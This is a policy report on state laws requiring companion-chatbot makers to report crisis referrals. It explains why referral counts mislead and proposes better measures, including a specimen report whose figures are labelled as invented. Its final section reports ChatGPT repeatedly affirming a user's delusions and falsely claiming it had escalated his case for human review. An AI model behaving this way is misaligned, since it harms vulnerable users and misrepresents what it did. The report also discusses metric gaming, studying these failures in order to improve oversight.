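Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must report to the state every year from 1 July 2027, 18 months before the first audits of children's chatbots are due. Washington and Oregon have passed reporting laws too. All three states require companies to describe their safeguards and disclose one number, a yearly count of crisis referrals. That count is a poor measure of how many users are in distress or how well a chatbot treats them.

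### California's SB 243

The governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must give a crisis referral to users who express suicidal thoughts. The yearly report goes to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lists its contents:

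- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office must post data from the reports on its website.

A report may include "only" these items. The law bans personal information separately, so this limit mainly keeps out context that readers would need, such as how many users the service has and how many are under 18. A company can publish those facts elsewhere. It could perhaps describe its classifier's accuracy as part of its detection protocol, but the law does not require it to.

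Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Experts dispute which methods qualify, and the report has no place for the results, so a company that estimated how many of its users express suicidal thoughts would have to leave that estimate out.

The law also doesn't specify whether operators should count referrals to all their users or only to Californians. If ChatGPT gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the worldwide count would be about 62 million a year. If 1% of those users were Californians, the state's count would be about 620,000.

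The law does not require anyone to check the figures companies report, and it gives the office that receives them no power to do so. This makes it believable that the public health department could collect and publish the figures with its existing staff, as the department said it could, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, but it would be hard to prove that a wrong count injured anyone.

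### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

SB 243 probably covers general assistants. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that this broad definition may cover tutors and general assistants.

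The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. People use ChatGPT for productivity, but also for many other purposes.

Technology companies read the definition the same way. In September 2025, a coalition led by TechNet, a trade group, complained that the definition still included general-purpose models and asked whether a model that ran a mock job interview would be meeting a user's "social needs". Lawmakers passed the bill without narrowing the definition further.

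Lawmakers used the same definition in the 2026 children's law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI supported the law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that the company could be liable under it.

A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still cite the analysis that records TechNet's complaint, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). It contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products sold as companions.

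### How SB 243 lost its audits

Earlier drafts of the bill required more. In spring 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill required regular outside audits and yearly counts of how many times an operator detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. By July, it also required a free public summary of each audit.

The second count would have been especially useful because it measured the chatbot's behavior. A chatbot that raises suicide with users who have not mentioned it may have a serious fault, and the report required by the enacted law will not reveal that fault.

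Lawyers for the legislature worried that the counts required by the chatbot bill, SB 243, might violate companies' free speech rights. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) pointed out that the chatbot bill likewise made companies identify and count particular things that users said. The committee thought the bill was narrower than the social media law and served a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but reported that the bill's author was willing to refine the wording.

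This concern may explain why lawmakers switched to a count of referrals, which records what the company did rather than what its users said. It doesn't explain why amendments on 4 September replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the legislature's later analyses give no reason for that change.

Industry opposition most likely explains the changes. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and their allies had called the audit and reporting rules too burdensome. CalMatters (2025) reported that another trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, moved from opposing the bill to supporting it after the changes. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed "major Big Tech industry pressure" and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

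The bill also lost supporters. The advocacy group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support, citing the loss of the audits and the "unacceptably long wait" until July 2027 for the first reports (Haworth, 2025, *SB 243*). The number of registered supporters fell from eight organizations in July to three on 10 September, when the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1.

### Why a count of referrals misleads

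Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 243, wanted companies to share referral counts to give "a better understanding of the frequency of this problem", according to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*. But the count also depends on how well a company detects distress.

Suppose three services each host 100 million conversations a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 100,000 of them. Each service makes one referral in every conversation it flags.

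| Service | Cases detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Referrals reported | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | None | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 30% | None | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | about 130,000 | 70,000 |

A and B have equally distressed users, but A reports three times as many referrals because it catches three times as many cases. B has the lowest count but misses 70% of the people who need help, so a low count isn't a sign of safety. A high count isn't a sign of good detection either, because C has the highest count and misses as many cases as B.

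If B improved its detection to match A's, its count would triple. Newspapers might report a mental health crisis among its users, when the only change was that more of them were getting referrals. A company that expects such headlines has a reason not to improve its detection.

SB 243 counts referrals, not people, so a company's total also depends on how often its model repeats a recommendation within a conversation. In conversations like those tested by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash keeps recommending outside help, while Claude Opus 5.5 soon stops. If every recommendation pointed to a helpline, one such conversation could add about ten referrals to Google's count and one to Anthropic's. The law also doesn't settle whether companies must count referrals that the model writes in its replies or only the helpline banners that their software displays.

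A very low count of referrals would still be informative. If a service has a million weekly users and they resemble ChatGPT's, about 1,500 of them will show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. One referral for each of them every week would total 78,000 a year. A service of that size that reported only 200 would need to explain the gap, even if its users were much less distressed than ChatGPT's.

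### Washington, Oregon and New York

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both signed in March 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. They also rely on a count of referrals but leave publication to the companies.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the count appears | State office's website | Company's website and app | Company's choice of public website |
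| Timing | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | No date given for each year's figure | By 31 December each year |
| Detection methods | "Evidence-based" | "Reasonable" | "Evidence-based" |
| Can the company add context? | Not in the report | Yes | Yes, but no personal information |
| ChatGPT covered? | Probably | Probably | Less likely |

Washington's rule puts the referral count where users are most likely to see it. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that the protocols must also cover eating disorders. The count could therefore include people whom California's does not, making the two hard to compare. Adding them would be worse, because a company that counts all its users worldwide could include the same referral in both.

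The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers fewer products. It applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A product must have all three features, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

But the protocols that Oregon will require companies to publish may reveal more. They must use clinical best practices to set out what else the chatbot does for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Outside tests have found the largest differences between chatbots at that stage.

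An early draft of Oregon's bill would have required companies to send their reports to the state's health authority. The Oregon Legislative Assembly changed this in February 2026, so no public body will collect the reports. Researchers will have to find each company's report page themselves, and they may not know which companies are required to have one.

Lines for Life, which runs a crisis line for teenagers, welcomed the law in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps* (2026) as a way to show "whether platforms are connecting people to help". It cites a study linking the launch of the national 988 helpline to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected. The study is encouraging evidence about the helpline, but a referral count can't show whether anyone who saw a referral message got in touch.

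New York's law took effect in November 2025. According to Health Law Advisor, it requires a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but it does not appear to require a public count. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed stronger requirements, including an outside audit at least every two years, a public summary and an annual report to the attorney general.

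### The attorney general's report that California dropped

Until August 2026, California's children's bill, SB 1119, would have required the attorney general to produce the same kind of annual report as AB 2023, starting in 2028. The report would have included audit summaries, trends and data on compliance rates, according to the California Legislature.

Lawmakers removed this duty before the final vote, as the bill's successive versions on CalMatters (2026) show. Cost may have been one reason, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations had expected "major costs annually". Some descriptions of the law still mention the report, including GovBuddy's summary, although the enacted text on the same page doesn't contain it.

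By 1 January 2028, the attorney general must set up a channel for complaints about companion chatbots. The law doesn't require the office to publish or count the complaints.

### What the public will learn in 2027 and 2028

The first new figures could come under Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027. The law requires companies to post the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year so, read literally, it requires them to post their 2026 counts as soon as it takes effect. Some companies may argue that they had no duty to keep count before then.

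California's first reports, from July 2027, will include referrals from 2026. The oldest could be 18 months old by then, and many will have come from models that companies have since replaced. Operators already have to publish details of their crisis protocols on their websites, so for most companies the main new information in the reports will be the number of referrals.

Also from July 2027, operators that let children use their services must publish a child safety policy describing in general terms how they identify children, respond to crises and prevent harm. Parents will be able to learn from these policies what a company intends to do, but they won't learn how often it succeeds.

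Oregon's first reports are due by the end of 2027, but they may be nearly empty. They cover 2026, when the law was not yet in force, so there would be no referrals under it to count. Companies could wait until 31 December 2028 to post their counts for 2027.

In 2028, readers will be able to compare years for the first time using California's second round of reports, but they will not be able to tell from the counts alone why the numbers rose or fell. Summaries of the children's audits might help, but companies can wait until spring 2029 to post the first ones.

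None of the three states requires companies to report figures on psychosis, mania or emotional reliance. Someone in a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks's would appear in the reported counts only if the chatbot gave them a crisis referral.

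## What should a regular report contain, and how often should it appear?

A chatbot maker's public report should estimate how many users show signs of distress and give the error rates behind that estimate. It should also include clinicians' grades for the chatbot's replies, users' own accounts, and the serious incidents the company has learned of. A quarterly schedule, with a short extra report after each major new model, would roughly match how often companies replace their models. No existing law requires all of this, but former regulators, researchers and clinicians have asked for most of it. Drug makers' safety reports and Meta's reports on social media show what works and what goes wrong in this kind of reporting.

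### What people have asked companies to publish

Georgetown Law's brief, written by three former officials, has the longest list of proposals. It calls for a public log of incidents and corrective measures, statistics on complaints, and any findings on how session length affects sycophancy. It also calls for companies to notify users whom a chatbot has exposed to harmful flattery. The list omits classifier error rates, which are needed to interpret a published prevalence.

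In comments to the Food and Drug Administration, Stanford HAI (2025) and scholars at two other universities asked companies to disclose which classifiers they use, how they consult clinicians, and when their chatbots refer people to professional care. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, recommend open methods and manual checks of any proportion that a language model has estimated.

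A company should give error rates for each category it reports, because a single overall accuracy figure can hide a failure in one category. The researchers used a language model to label the chatbot logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, then compared a sample of its labels with their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.57 overall, close to the 0.61 among the human labelers. But agreement was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

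| Content | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|
| The same measures, repeated over time | Steven Adler, Georgetown Law |
| How the company measures distress | Georgetown Law, Stanford HAI, Moore and colleagues |
| How it consults clinicians | Georgetown Law, Stanford HAI |
| Incidents and adverse effects | Georgetown Law, Moore and colleagues, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) |
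| Safety research, including bad results | Georgetown Law, Moore and colleagues |
| When the chatbot points users to help | Stanford HAI |
| Complaints | Georgetown Law |

The proposals differ most over who should see the data. Moore and colleagues want companies to give researchers and health authorities anonymized records of adverse events through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because those cases may contain early warning signs. Psychiatric Times calls for public reporting of all adverse effects. This is impossible to do literally, because nobody can tell from a conversation alone whether the chatbot caused the distress. It makes more sense to publish totals and let researchers study individual records under supervision.

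Companies have already shared some material. OpenAI worked with more than 80 mental health experts to develop an open test of chatbot replies, which it announced in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the nonprofit AI lab Transluce anonymized information on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used this information to publish a privacy-protecting dataset, so privacy and trade secrets do not rule out all disclosure about real conversations.

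### Lessons from Meta's reports

Meta has published figures on harmful content on Facebook since May 2018, and later added figures for Instagram. Maynard notes in *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report* that no single law requires these reports.

Their central measure is prevalence, which for Meta means the share of content views that showed content that broke its rules. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how staff sample views, more heavily where violations are more likely, and label the content shown. The company publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare to estimate precisely. For suicide and self-injury content in late 2021, the upper limit was 0.05% of views on each platform.

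Chatbot makers should copy two features of this method. Meta publishes its uncertainty, and it samples from content that its automated systems did not flag, which a count of flagged content would miss. Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the violations it acted on that it found before anyone reported them. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Meta concedes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". California's count of crisis referrals also leaves out the cases that were missed.

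Meta promised an independent audit of these figures in August 2020 and chose the accounting firm EY the following May (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). The result appeared in May 2022, 21 months after the promise. If a chatbot audit took that long, few people would probably still be using the model it described.

According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated its figures correctly. But EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on whether reviewers had labeled content correctly. It also warned that different acceptable techniques could produce "materially different measurements". In an earlier and broader outside review, an advisory group considered whether the published measures were the most informative ones, according to Meta's *An Independent Report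 on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

**The user survey.** In summer 2021, Instagram asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Users reported much more harm than the official figures showed. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, told executives that year that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, NDTV reports. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% reported unwanted sexual advances in the same period, according to Fortune (2023).

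That autumn, Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) reported that 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying content. Such a low figure can be accurate even if bad experiences are common. At that rate, someone who sees 300 items a day will see bullying about once a week. The measure also leaves out private messages, where many unwanted advances probably arrive, and anything upsetting that Meta's rules allow. In slides that became public through a lawsuit, Meta (2024) acknowledged that an existing survey focused on policy violations and that users also had bad experiences for other reasons.

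Meta did not publish the survey at the time. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, later testified that the company generally doesn't share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). People do misremember, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, but these are reasons to publish a survey with its response rate rather than withhold it. Béjar told senators that the company was "grading its own homework", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. He wanted Mark Zuckerberg to be required to disclose the survey results on every earnings call, according to ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*.

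**Changes in measurement.** In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta deserves credit for giving this explanation, which may well be right, but it published no estimate of what the old procedures would have found, so readers can't check the explanation.

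Meta also announced that it would use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. In the overview of the following one, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta said that nudity on Facebook had fallen because language models were removing more of it. The overview does not mention whether AI had also changed how nudity was measured, and such a change could account for part of the fall.

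A change in a company's rules can also hide a problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*), while Meta reported mostly steady prevalence. Both could be right, because Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 and may no longer have counted some of those comments. Advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 users, and most felt less safe after the change (404 Media, *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*). The survey covered only groups that Meta's rules single out for protection, so it can't show how users in general felt.

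### Lessons from drug safety

Psychiatric Times proposes drug regulation as a model for regulating chatbots. Regulators monitor medicines after release in two main ways, and both would need some changes to work for chatbots.

The first is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them. Britain set up its system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964 after thalidomide injured thousands of unborn children. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the drug's label has 15 days to tell the FDA.

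Most side effects never reach these systems. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% went unreported. Multiplying the reports by 17 would not reliably correct for this, because the share that people report varies. If a newspaper story raised that share from 6% to 12%, reports would double even though the drug was no more dangerous.

Regulators therefore use these reports mainly to notice patterns. A common method compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for others:

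reporting ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the effect) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 complaints about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 10 of 1,000 about its competitors. The ratio is 3, which is a reason to investigate. Under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio if it affects all kinds of complaint equally, but it does if newspapers have just reported on delusions among that chatbot's users.

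Collections of volunteered stories about chatbots, such as the Human Line Project's, have the same uses and limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* calls its findings "preliminary signal detection", borrowing the drug regulators' term.

Under-reporting may be even worse for chatbots. Someone who believes a delusion has no reason to complain about it, so companies should also accept reports from relatives. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they turned to chatbots mostly because they feared burdening others, being judged, or facing consequences they could not control. People with those fears seem unlikely to fill in a complaint form.

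The second way is the periodic safety report. The manufacturer chooses a cut-off date and combines side effect reports with studies, sales figures and estimates of how many people took the drug. It then reassesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the regulator reviews that judgment. The standard schedule in the European Union is a report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. US companies report quarterly for three years and then annually.

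Chatbot reports should cover benefits as well as harms, because a model that refused to discuss feelings might cause fewer incidents but also fail to help people who could have benefited. Safety reports on drugs become less frequent over time because the drug stays the same and doctors learn its effects. Reports on a chatbot whose model changes every few months should not become less frequent in the same way, because each change can alter its effects.

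### A specimen report

**Every figure in this sample report is invented.** It covers a fictional service, Example Chat, from April to June 2027. The service has 50 million weekly users and replaced model M4 with M5 on 12 May.

The first table covers an average week. Clinicians check flagged users every quarter. Once a year, they also read conversations from a much larger sample of unflagged users to estimate how many cases the classifiers catch.

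| Sign | Users flagged | Flags that are right | True cases caught | Estimated share of users (95% range) | Estimated share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.18% | 62% | 80% | 0.14% (0.11–0.19%) | 0.020% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.10% | 36% | 60% | 0.06% (0.04–0.11%) | 0.012% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.28% | 50% | 70% | 0.20% (0.16–0.27%) | 0.030% |

Readers can check the estimates themselves. For suicidal planning or intent, 0.18% × 62% gives the share of users the classifier correctly flagged, and dividing by 80% adds the cases it missed. The result is 0.14%, or 70,000 people.

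The second table shows grades for a random sample of 7,000 replies to users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. A reply is a serious failure if it encourages harm or gives dangerous information. Lesser failures include cold or unhelpful replies.

| Group | Share of users with these signs | Replies graded | Any failure | Serious failure (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 13–17 | 0.25% | 1,500 | 7.0% | 0.8% (0.4–1.4%) |
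| Ages 18–29 | 0.20% | 2,500 | 6.0% | 0.6% (0.3–1.0%) |
| Ages 30 and over | 0.10% | 3,000 | 5.8% | 0.6% (0.3–0.9%) |
| Up to 10 user messages | Not applicable | 4,000 | 4.0% | 0.3% (0.2–0.5%) |
| 11–50 user messages | Not applicable | 2,000 | 7.0% | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) |
| More than 50 user messages | Not applicable | 1,000 | 13.0% | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) |

The differences in serious failures between age groups could be due to chance. The difference between short and long conversations is too large to be explained by chance, so Example Chat's engineers should work on long conversations first.

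| Users' accounts and incidents | This quarter | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: the chatbot helped me feel better this week | 31% | 32% |
| Survey: a conversation made me feel worse this week | 6.0% (5.3–6.7%) | 5.5% (4.9–6.1%) |
| Complaints about mental health | 1,240 | 610 |
| Serious incidents reported to the company | 14 | 11 |
| Median time until staff reviewed a serious incident | 19 hours | 26 hours |

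**Notes to the specimen.** Of the 20,000 users invited to take the survey, 5,000 answered. Complaints rose after a television documentary in May. Outside clinicians have finished reviewing nine of the 14 incidents. They judged that the chatbot probably contributed to two and probably did not contribute to three, and they did not have enough evidence to decide on the other four. From 1 May, "emotional reliance" also covers users who cancel plans with other people to keep chatting.

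If the survey is representative, 3 million people had a conversation that made them feel worse, at least 15 times as many as showed any of the signs in the first table. As at Instagram, the survey covers experiences that the company's categories leave out. Most of these people were probably not in crisis, but the report would miss them without the survey.

An average can hide harm to a small group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* found that the benefits people reported from chatbots were widespread, but the harms were not. A report should therefore break down survey results by age, heavy use and previous mental illness where enough people in each group respond.

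A fuller version could also count particular chatbot behaviors in ordinary conversations. In the 19 people's logs, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may prolong conversations, or long conversations may produce them. Even so, a sudden rise in these messages after a model update would be worth knowing about, and counting them requires no judgment about a user's mental state.

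Detailed coverage of a suicide can lead vulnerable people to imitate it, so the report should give only totals for incidents and never mention methods or quote final conversations. It should also point readers to help and explain that a sign of distress is not a diagnosis. Without that explanation, readers may conclude that anyone who confides in a chatbot is ill or dangerous, which would add to the fear of judgment that keeps some users from telling anyone else.

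Privacy limits how finely a company can divide its figures. A table of 13-year-olds with signs of psychosis in one small state might describe three people, and their classmates might recognize them. Companies should merge or withhold small groups and say where they did. The yearly check of unflagged users also requires clinicians to read many people's messages, which is a good reason not to do it every quarter.

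Companies that worry about exposing trade secrets or helping users evade detection can still publish error rates. Reporting that a classifier catches 80% of cases doesn't reveal its code or the phrases that trigger it. Exact thresholds and test conversations are more sensitive, and an auditor can examine those in private.

### How to keep the figures comparable

Example Chat reported emotional reliance at 0.16% last quarter and 0.20% this quarter, an apparent rise of 25%. Because the definition changed between the two reports, the company applies both the old and new definitions to the same sample of this quarter's conversations to find out how much of the rise is real.

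| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 0.16% | Not measured |
| April–June | 0.17% | 0.20% |

The new definition accounts for three-quarters of the apparent rise. The remaining increase, from 0.16% to 0.17%, is well within the margin of error. To draw a continuous chart, the company can multiply the earlier figure by 0.20/0.17, which gives about 0.19%. This assumes that the ratio between the figures under the two definitions was the same in both quarters, so the report should mark the adjusted figure as an estimate.

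The same overlap works for a new classifier, but if the definition hasn't changed, the old and new classifiers should give about the same prevalence once the company has corrected each for its own errors. A large gap between the corrected figures means at least one of the published error rates is wrong. The raw flagged shares can differ a lot even when both error rates are right.

Applying both methods to the same sample also gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples, because only the conversations on which the methods disagree affect the difference between their results. The company has to keep the old classifier running for a quarter or two, but it doesn't need to retain old conversations that users may want to delete.

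Clinicians' standards can shift as well. Meta's figures rose after it retrained its reviewers, although the written rules may not have changed. A company could detect this by mixing a few hundred previously graded conversations into each quarter's work without telling the clinicians which ones they are. If the clinicians now fail replies they used to pass, the company should disclose this in the report before stating that the chatbot has become worse.

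Because real conversations change with the news, the school year and the people who use the product, companies can add a fixed test, run on each new model under the same conditions. Transluce's *Mental Health Evaluation*, published in August 2026, covered more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 AI model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

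That is strong evidence of improvement on these tests, but many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Developers may also learn to do well on a test that never changes. A report should keep some test conversations so that results can be compared over time, replace others each year, and give the results for the two groups separately.

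### How often should reports appear?

Transluce's 77 variants came from eight developers over about 26 months, or roughly one per developer every two to three months. Some were probably different settings of the same model, so developers replace models somewhat less often than that. Even so, a yearly report would often combine several models, and a dangerous one could be released and replaced without noticeably changing the average.

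| Schedule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Cheapest; large samples; avoids seasonal swings | Too late to affect most models; averages several together |
| Quarterly | Reveals trends while a model may still be in use | More reading for clinicians; small changes may be chance |
| After each major release | Links a change to a particular model | Few serious incidents to study; companies may dispute what is "major" |

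Georgetown Law asks for "real-time disclosure of safety data". That suits urgent warnings but would work badly for prevalence. In the specimen, the quarterly estimate for psychosis or mania already runs from 0.04% to 0.11%. Changes in a daily figure would mostly reflect chance and the news, and companies and journalists would waste time explaining them.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that from 2026 the company publishes its enforcement reports every six months instead of every three, to match EU reporting requirements. The reports still break the figures down by quarter, but a problem that began in January might not become public until after June. If a chatbot company reported on this schedule, it might replace the model responsible before the problem became public.

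A combination of quarterly, annual and post-release reports would serve readers best. Companies could publish the main rates, graded replies, complaints and incidents every quarter. Once a year, they could add the more expensive work, such as the search for missed cases and an outside audit. Within about 30 days of a major release, they could publish a short comparison of the old and new models. Introducing the new model to randomly chosen users first would make that comparison fairer.

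A simple rule would require that extra report whenever a new model, or a major change to its instructions or memory, reaches a tenth of users. The trigger should not depend on the company's opinion of the risk, whereas the trigger for California's extra audits for children's chatbots does. Small companies could report twice a year, with figures split into fewer categories, because they would have too few cases for precise quarterly figures.

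### Gaming and the penalty for candor

Once a company's reputation depends on a number, its staff have a reason to improve it by any available means. They could narrow the definition of suicidal intent or set the classifier to ignore vague statements. They could also train the chatbot to change the subject whenever someone sounded sad. Users would then mention suicide less often, and the measured prevalence would fall without anyone being safer.

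Publishing several measures makes manipulation harder. If prevalence fell by a third while the survey results and complaints stayed the same, readers would have reason to ask what had changed. Grading replies would also reveal whether a chatbot avoided the subject, if the clinicians' guide counted avoidance as a failure. A company could still manipulate all the measures together, so after the figures are published, an outside auditor should choose a quarter at random and recheck it.

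Companies that report honestly also risk having their figures used against them. OpenAI was unusual in publishing an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, and its critics now use it against the company. A summary by Stanford researchers, for example, cites the figure of more than a million users a week as evidence of the dangers of chatbots. The figure is relevant, but a company that has published nothing can't be criticized in this way, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

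When one company starts reporting, others sometimes follow. Meta said in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) that it had been the first in its industry to publish prevalence and that some others now did too. But because reporting was voluntary, Meta could still withhold its user survey, which had worse results.

A law requiring every large chatbot maker to publish on the same day and in the same form would remove most of the penalty for publishing. Correcting rates for how well each company detects distress would also protect the companies that detect it well, since catching more cases would no longer make their users look more distressed. Reports should give rates beside totals, because a service with a billion users will have more people in crisis than one with a million.

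In the United States, a law requiring companies to report figures on what users say might face the same free speech objection that California's lawyers raised against SB 243. Focusing the law on the chatbot's replies and the company's response to incidents could reduce that risk, but the reports would reveal less about how many users are in distress.

Companies may also fear that plaintiffs will treat each reported incident as an admission of fault. Under US drug regulations, a manufacturer that reports a side effect does not thereby admit that its drug caused it, and may deny it in court. A chatbot law could include the same rule without shielding the company from evidence about what its model did.

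## What have investigations of individual incidents found?

Investigators have reconstructed Allan Brooks's case and several others from conversation logs, interviews with staff and court filings. A quarterly report might count Brooks as one user with signs of psychosis or mania, but it could not explain what happened to him. The best-documented findings are that ChatGPT falsely told a distressed man it had reported his case to OpenAI, and that OpenAI released a more sycophantic model despite some testers' doubts. No investigation has shown how often such failures harm people, and in most cases it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed to the harm.

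### Allan Brooks's 21 days with ChatGPT

Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT told him more than fifty times that it was, according to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. The episode lasted 21 days in May 2025, according to aggregoctt's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Fortune reports that Brooks stopped believing in the discovery with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and worried afterwards that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

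Kashmir Hill of The New York Times profiled Brooks and then put him in touch with Steven Adler. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed the full transcript, more than a million words long, with Brooks's permission. In the transcript, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

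Once Brooks realized he had been deluded, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

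ChatGPT could not start a human review or check whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that its claims to the contrary were convincing enough to make even Adler, who had spent years at OpenAI, doubt his own expertise. Adler could read the claims in the transcript, but he needed OpenAI to confirm that they were false, which the company did by email. OpenAI confirmed only what ChatGPT could do, not whether its systems had flagged any of Brooks's messages in May.

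ChatGPT may have misled other users besides Brooks in this way. Adler mentions another man, who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the conversations and offered to share the transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing its memories. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots' factual errors. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, got no better response. Adler sympathized with the company over the volume of messages it receives, but OpenAI can't count mental health complaints accurately if its staff file them under personalization.

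In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers that use a language model to look for emotionally significant behavior in chatbot conversations. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's transcript. In a sample of 200 messages, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

OpenAI therefore had tools that could have detected this pattern two months before the spiral began. But agreement is often harmless, and judging how unusual these percentages are would require running the same classifiers on ordinary conversations from the same month. Brooks's case is also easier to recognize in hindsight than it would have been to find among hundreds of millions of users. If one ordinary user in a thousand produced a similar pattern of flags, OpenAI would have had around 800,000 people to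 review.

Adler could read everything that Brooks and ChatGPT wrote, but not OpenAI's internal alerts or its staff's messages about the case. His main recommendation on the false report is that companies give a chatbot an accurate list of its own features and regularly check that it describes them honestly, which is a modest step and easy to test.

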